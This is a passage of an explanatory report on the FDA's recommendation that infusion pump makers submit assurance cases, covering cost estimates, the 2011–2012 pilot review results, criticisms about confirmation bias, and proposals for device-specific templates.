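The FDA responded to two more comments in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2014). One commenter estimated that a team already experienced with assurance cases would need about 560 hours, or 10 hours per hazard. The other, the developer of the IPAC template, had informally surveyed pump manufacturers. Their answers averaged 12.83 person-months, and the highest was 36.

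The FDA priced the work at $65 an hour. This table applies that rate to every estimate and assumes 160 working hours in a month:

| Estimate | Time per case | Hours | Cost at $65 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 2010 | 1 hour per hazard | 56 | $3,640 |
| FDA, 2013 and 2014 | 2 hours per hazard | 112 | $7,280 |
| Commenter, experienced team | 10 hours per hazard | 560 | $36,400 |
| Industry survey, average | 12.83 person-months | about 2,050 | about $133,000 |
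| Industry survey, highest | 36 person-months | 5,760 | about $374,000 |

The survey average is about 18 times the FDA's final figure. The FDA declined to use the survey average because the commenter had not explained the method or given the number of hours in a person-month. That is a fair objection to an informal survey, but no plausible number of hours in a person-month would explain the difference.

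The FDA mainly replied that the commenters were counting work they already had to do. Design controls, part of the FDA's quality rules, require manufacturers to plan, check and document the design of a device. The agency said the 560-hour estimate included gathering data from all parts of product development and holding a review across departments, both of which fell under design controls. It had already counted that time in a separate paperwork approval. The FDA acknowledged that developing argument structures was time-consuming, but said that in its experience much of the effort went into finding the hazards and effective ways to control them.

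The FDA was therefore measuring only the extra time needed to turn existing engineering work into an assurance case, while the survey asked for all the time and resources needed to prepare one. The extra work might be modest for a company that had already analysed its hazards thoroughly. A company that had not would have to do much more, though the FDA could reply that the company should have done this work anyway. Even so, 112 hours looks low. Two hours is not long to write, review and revise the argument about a flat battery, which has separate claims about the timing of the alarm, the nurse's response and the noise on the ward.

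The FDA based its estimate on how much information it expected in a case, public comments, talks with industry and its own work on argument structures. The hourly rate came from the wages of marketing managers and lawyers, although engineers would presumably do much of the work. None of the figures above came from timing people at work, and manufacturers had an interest in giving high numbers. The cost would be hardest on small businesses, which the FDA estimated at about a quarter of those affected.

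The FDA's statement also gives two different figures for how many manufacturers would submit a case. Its table uses 31, for a total of 3,472 hours a year. That number was originally the average number of pump submissions per year. The text uses 46, the number of pump manufacturers in the agency's registration database, for a total of 5,152 hours and $334,880. Both totals assume 112 hours per case.

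### The paperwork notices of 2017

Three years later, in March 2017, the FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Safety Assurance Case* (2017) proposed extending the paperwork approval. The estimate was still 112 hours for each of 31 respondents, but the FDA now described 31 as the number of manufacturers in its database; it had previously counted 46 there.

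That August the FDA withdrew the proposal and ended the separate approval. The agency explained in its withdrawal notice (2017) that its general paperwork approval for 510(k)s already included the time spent on assurance cases. The recommendation did not change, and the FDA wrote that the 2014 guidance still represented its current thinking.

The explanation seems to conflict with the earlier numbers. The FDA's standard 510(k) form now lists an average of 79 hours for the whole submission, less than the 112 hours the FDA had estimated for the assurance case alone. The figures can both be right, since the average covers every kind of device and most are not infusion pumps. But for the same reason, the average doesn't show how much work an assurance case is for a pump manufacturer.

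### The position in 2026

In September 2026 the FDA's website still listed the 2014 guidance as final. The agency replaced its 2005 guidance on software documentation in June 2023 and has since added a note about software. Infusion pumps used to fall under the "Major Level of Concern" and now generally need the "Enhanced Documentation Level", though the right level depends on the device. The note does not change the recommendation to submit an assurance case.

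The quality rules the FDA relied on in its reply about costs have also changed in form. When the FDA (2026) cleared an update to ICU Medical's LifeShield software in April, it cited the design controls in ISO 13485, an international quality management standard, instead of its own older text. Manufacturers still have to review and approve design changes, even those that need no new 510(k).

The public part of a clearance gives only a limited view of the safety argument. Much of the LifeShield summary is a side-by-side comparison with the previous version. It reports that ICU Medical had "effectively mitigated" the identified risks of changes to the drug library software. Some summaries refer to an assurance case. Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, mentions one in its account of an older clearance for the CADD-Solis pump.

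The public record of a 2025 clearance for a Baxter pump, reproduced in Innolitics' *Spectrum IQ Infusion System with Dose IQ Safety Software* (2025), covers software and labelling changes that Baxter made after two recalls. The pump detects single large bubbles and also adds up smaller ones, ignoring those under 10 microlitres. At room temperature, it sounds an alarm when more than 1 mL of air accumulates over 15 minutes. A table comparing the pump with the older model lists the same limits for both but does not explain why 1 mL is safe for the patient. An assurance case should give that reason, but the FDA treats the case as part of the 510(k) file and protects any trade secrets or confidential commercial information in it.

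## What happened when the FDA reviewed the arguments?

The first assurance cases for infusion pumps disappointed the FDA, and preparing them slowed manufacturers down. After a pilot of 30 submissions, the agency reported more clearances and fewer withdrawals, but no significant change in its own review time. It gave no figures for these results.

### How to test an assurance case

In 2009, before the FDA had any pump cases to review, Weinstock and Goodenough described how a reviewer should test one. The reviewer has to understand the case, find its arguments sound and supported by the evidence, and believe it covers everything relevant to safety.

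The reviewer first checks that every claim and piece of evidence connects to the top claim, and that every branch ends in evidence or in another assurance case that someone has already reviewed. Claims must also be worded as statements that can be true or false, such as "staff can hear the alarm on a busy ward", and evidence must be a thing, such as "results of the alarm volume tests". A manufacturer that writes "the alarm is loud enough" in an evidence circle has made a claim without supporting it. The SEI's own pump case would fail the structural check because it leaves the branch on pump malfunction undeveloped.

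Next, the reviewer asks whether each claim follows from whatever supports it. The connection should be obvious to a reasonably knowledgeable reader, and an argument is less persuasive if the reviewer has to work it out. Weinstock and Goodenough listed several weaknesses to look for. The examples in this table are invented and use the flat battery again:

| Weakness | Example |
|---|---|
| Incomplete argument | The manufacturer promises to address every known cause of under-infusion but leaves out a blocked line |
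| Claim too narrow | The manufacturer claims only that staff can hear the alarm in a silent room |
| Incomplete evidence | The manufacturer ran the battery tests with new batteries only |
| Interdependent support | The battery tests and the analysis of the algorithm both rely on the same wrong figure for how batteries age |
| Indirect evidence | Few hospitals reported flat batteries in an earlier model, perhaps because nurses kept it plugged in |
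| Circular reasoning | The manufacturer defines a safe alarm as one that meets its specification, then argues that the alarm is safe because it meets the specification |

Someone who knows little about pumps could find a branch of the argument that has no evidence, but spotting the wrong figure for battery ageing takes knowledge of batteries and enough time to read both analyses.

### What the SEI researchers expected

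Weinstock and Goodenough expected assurance cases to make reviews faster and more accurate, especially where a manufacturer reused an argument pattern that reviewers had already accepted. They also expected changes to a pump's design to take less work to review, since the reviewer would need to recheck only the parts of the case that the change affected.

They also warned that the FDA would first have to decide how much evidence was enough, how to use it, who owned evidence that contained trade secrets, and how manufacturers should submit it. The validity of an argument should not depend on the reviewer's experience, and the FDA would have to treat companies fairly whether or not they wrote a case. One way to introduce the method gradually was to begin with off-the-shelf components that many devices share, but the FDA started with whole pumps.

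### The first submissions

In August 2010, four months after the draft guidance, the FDA said that manufacturers' first attempts at assurance cases had not been particularly successful, according to The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says*. That month, FDAnews reported that Baxter wanted the FDA to delay the guidance by 12 to 18 months and clarify its most confusing provisions, including the request for an assurance case.

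Richard Chapman, who headed the FDA branch that reviewed the pumps, also said that preparing the cases was holding up submissions, according to The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says*. Industry speakers at an FDA workshop thought stricter requirements might reduce recalls but could also delay safer designs, as reported in The Gray Sheet's *FDA, Industry Discuss Regulatory Impacts Of Infusion Pump Safety Steps*. Such delays matter because hospitals keep using their old pumps while they wait for better ones.

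In April 2011, Weinstock said the cases reviewed by the FDA were falling short partly because they had too few "stepping stones", the intermediate claims that connect the top claim to the evidence. A case might jump from "the manufacturer has dealt with the flat battery hazard" straight to a test report, without any claim about whether a nurse has time to respond. Weinstock added that the criteria for evaluating cases were still subjective. Manufacturers therefore could not be sure in advance how many steps a reviewer would want.

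Reviewers were also short of time. Paul Jones, an FDA engineer who had helped write the hazard list for the generic infusion pump, gave an AAMI class with slides titled *Thoughts on Assurance Cases* (Jones, 2011). One slide joked about a day in the life of a regulator with the line "and 3 more of these are ...". The next had only the word "Confidence" and some question marks.

### The pilot of 30 submissions

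In January 2011 the FDA announced that it would evaluate assurance cases as part of a plan to strengthen the 510(k) programme. In a 2017 paperwork notice, it called this work "beta testing". *Accomplishments*, the FDA's progress table for the plan, dates the start of the pilot to 31 March 2011. But the 30 submissions in the pilot date from April 2010 to August 2012, according to the FDA's page on the pump initiative. The FDA seems to have counted submissions from before the pilot formally began, possibly including the unsuccessful early ones.

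The FDA wanted to learn what worried manufacturers about assurance cases and how to explain the cases more clearly. It found that when submissions included assurance cases, manufacturers took longer to answer its questions, but they withdrew fewer submissions and more pumps gained clearance. The FDA's review time did not change significantly.

The pilot therefore did not show the faster reviews that had been predicted. If manufacturers took longer to reply and the FDA was no quicker, the total wait probably grew. With only 30 submissions, a moderate change in review time could have gone unnoticed. Reviewers also have time limits for 510(k)s. In its 2014 paperwork statement, the FDA expected reviews with assurance cases to stay within those limits and did not plan to hire more reviewers. A reviewer with more to read and the same deadline might read less closely rather than take longer.

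The FDA did not report separately on modified pumps, so the pilot does not test the prediction about design changes. In the same statement, the agency gave a different reason for wanting a case when a pump changes. Manufacturers typically analyse how a change affects the part they altered, but a case written for the whole pump is more likely to show effects elsewhere. That would make the review more thorough but might not make it shorter.

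The increase in clearances is harder to interpret. An assurance case may have helped manufacturers understand a reviewer's objection and fix the problem, which would also explain the longer replies. But the FDA did not say what it was comparing the 30 submissions with. Elsewhere it had given an average of 31 pump submissions a year, or about 70 over the period of the pilot. Either the pilot left out more than half of them, or companies were submitting fewer pumps. If companies with weaker pumps did not submit them, the success rate would have risen even if the arguments made no difference.

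The FDA was making other changes at the same time, any of which could have affected how many questions manufacturers received and how many submissions succeeded. Besides offering early meetings and software checks, in November 2011 it began inspecting all 20 registered companies then making infusion pumps. Between September 2011 and April 2012 it also introduced a certification programme for reviewers, new rules on who must approve requests for more data, a procedure for changes of reviewer, and a pilot for sorting submissions on arrival. No fuller account of the assurance case pilot appears to be public.

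Interviews offer some evidence that the cases improved communication. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, spoke to nine people, including two assessors from an unnamed US federal certifying agency. One assessor said that when there was a problem, an assurance case let the agency be "less ambiguous and more focused" in explaining it. Both assessors usually found cases easier to review when manufacturers had built them with commercial software. The nine interviewees as a group rated navigating a large case as the biggest challenge. The researchers had invited 45 people, and the nine who took part may have been more interested in assurance cases than most.

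*From Infusion Pumps to Algorithms*, an opinion piece in MedTech Spectrum, gives a manufacturer's view. Its writer started work on a pump's assurance case in 2017 and at first could not see what it would add to the design documents, risk files and test reports, but came to value it for bringing together the technology, its users and the conditions of clinical work. The piece also recommends assurance cases for AI used in medical care, because testing alone cannot fully predict how such systems behave. It includes no data on whether the pump became safer.

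### What the FDA learned to ask for

The final guidance makes seven recommendations based on the FDA's experience reviewing assurance cases. One is to include a confidence case, a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete and accurate. It should cover the techniques and procedures the manufacturer used as well as the results. For example, a company might argue that it had searched recall databases for similar pumps, that nurses had worked on the analysis alongside engineers, and that a second team using another method had found nothing new.

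Another is a traceability analysis, which links every hazardous situation to at least one control and shows that the manufacturer has verified and validated every control in the final design. This would reveal a listed hazard, such as a blocked line, that the company had forgotten to control. The confidence case matters because the analysis would not reveal a hazard missing from the list.

Manufacturers should also justify what counts as acceptable performance for each control. For the battery alarm, they should explain why 10 minutes is enough warning. Weinstock described this kind of intermediate step as missing.

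For a complex pump, the FDA suggests separate arguments for software, human factors (how people use the device) and reliability. Presumably, specialists could then each review the part they know best. A manufacturer that uses its own format instead of a common one should add an executive summary to help the FDA navigate the argument.

FDA reviewers also compare the argument with postmarket data (data on pumps already in use), and the agency suggests that manufacturers do the same before they submit. It advises manufacturers to talk to the agency early, which it says has benefited them.

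These recommendations don't specify how much evidence is enough. According to the guidance, which Chapman quoted in 2015, the amount and type of evidence vary with the pump's technology and intended uses, and the manufacturer should give confidence that its selection of evidence is complete. A company that wants a more definite answer has to ask the FDA about its own pump, so the recommendation to meet with the FDA early may be the most useful of the seven.

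### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she used the term only for an argument for why a system is safe. According to Hawkins's summary, she objects that such arguments encourage confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

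Hawkins linked this criticism to Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people. Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) noted that medical devices increasingly needed safety cases, and cited research suggesting that writing one free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

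The bias could also affect the regulator. In Rae and Ladkin (2014), *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae relayed Leveson's suggestion that regulators who read safety cases come to share the mindset of the people who wrote them, when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve designs in civil aerospace did not then suffer badly from the same bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a longer message to the list, mentions companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and reports seeing no systematic bias among the assessors.

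This is one person's impression, and people find it hard to notice their own bias. The comparison with aerospace is still useful because confirmation bias predates assurance cases. Pump makers had always chosen which tests to run and wanted them to go well. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some other criticisms of safety cases but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible.

The FDA's recommendations partly reduce it. A confidence case makes the manufacturer explain how it looked for hazards, so the reviewer can challenge the search as well as the results. But the same company writes the confidence case, with the same interest in a favourable answer. It is also difficult to argue that a hazard analysis is complete, as the FDA was asking manufacturers to do. Jones, an FDA engineer, considered this a research problem and included the question "How does one know a hazard analysis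 is complete?" in *High Confidence Medical Device, Software, and Systems*, a set of slides on FDA research.

The check against postmarket data is a better safeguard, because the manufacturer does not choose which problems occur in hospitals. If a company argues that its keypad is reliable, but users of its previous model kept reporting tenfold errors, the reviewer has good reason to doubt the argument. The check works less well for a feature with no history, or for errors that nobody reports.

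### Templates for each type of device

Wassyng, Singh and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada thought the FDA should have been more specific about what an assurance case should look like. In *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, they argued that if every manufacturer structures its case differently, reviewers will struggle to gain experience in finding flaws. They also said that many industrial cases divide a claim into smaller ones without explaining why the smaller claims together prove the larger one. They could not cite examples because the cases they had seen were confidential, so outsiders cannot check how common the problem is.

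Their solution was a template for each type of product, such as infusion pumps or radiation treatment machines. Industry, academics and regulators would write each template together before a manufacturer starts development. It would contain an almost complete argument, a list of the evidence needed and the criteria the evidence must meet, with gaps for the details of a particular device. They hoped such templates could eventually replace standards that mainly regulate the development process.

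One example concerns buffer overflows, the type of software fault behind the Baxter pump death. The claim is that the software is free of common runtime errors. The argument is that static analysis, in which a program examines the code without running it, found no unresolved faults, and the evidence is the analysis results. The FDA already recommends this analysis in its guidance. A manufacturer can strengthen the argument by using a programming language that prevents many of these errors.

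Wassyng and colleagues also disagreed with the SEI researchers about how to organise a case. They would start with whether the device does what its users need and put hazards lower down. The top claim would rest on four others: the requirements are correct, the device meets them without adding new hazards, it stays safe when someone modifies it, and it stays safe when hardware fails. They argued for this order because people find ways around a device that does not do its job. They had heard of staff removing a protective cone from a radiation machine because they could not otherwise treat obese patients. An analysis that starts with hazards can include such misuse only if someone thinks of it.

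The FDA left the format open and only encouraged manufacturers to reuse argument patterns that suit their pump. Wassyng and colleagues recognised that the agency is reluctant to tell companies how to make their devices, but replied that a template mostly specifies what evidence to provide and leaves the company to decide how to get it. Jones was closer to their view and listed among the lessons of experience with assurance cases that a regulator or third party must provide a template for the claims. AAMI's worked example for infusion pumps later met part of this need.

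The McMaster researchers acknowledged that a template makes it easy to comply without thinking, but they expected detailed criteria for the evidence to limit this. Weinstock, however, said an advantage of patterns was that the FDA could review a device "without ever looking at the argument". This would save time, but it would also bring back the checklist that assurance cases were supposed to improve on. A shared template seems most useful for well-understood problems such as buffer overflows. Reviewers could then spend the time they save on whatever is new about the pump.

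### Did pumps become safer?

In its Federal Register (2014) notice announcing the final guidance, the FDA described assurance cases as one method of improving pump safety. The agency expected this improvement, but nothing it has reported about the pilot shows whether fewer patients were harmed. The pilot measured how submissions fared in review, and a pump that gets through review smoothly can still fail in use.

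The FDA has also reported better results from its inspections of pump manufacturers, again without giving figures. Companies with serious findings faced continued surveillance or re-inspection until they fixed the problems, and the others could expect an inspection every two years. These inspections are a more direct explanation for the improvement than the assurance cases are.

Recalls have continued since 2014. The Medfusion 4000 syringe pump had a Class I recall, and Baxter recalled the Spectrum IQ twice before its 2025 clearance. These recalls do not show that assurance cases failed, because it is not clear from the public record what argument, if any, the FDA had reviewed for the faulty part. Simply comparing recall counts with the 87 from 2005 through 2009 would not show whether assurance cases work either, because recalls can rise when pumps get worse or when companies and inspectors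 find more of the faults.

A better study would compare the number of serious events per pump in use between pumps that had an assurance case and similar pumps that did not. As part of its 510(k) plan, the FDA investigated why devices whose makers cited more than five predicates seemed to have higher average rates of adverse event reports. It could study assurance cases in a similar way, though 30 submissions might be too few to reveal a difference in rare injuries.
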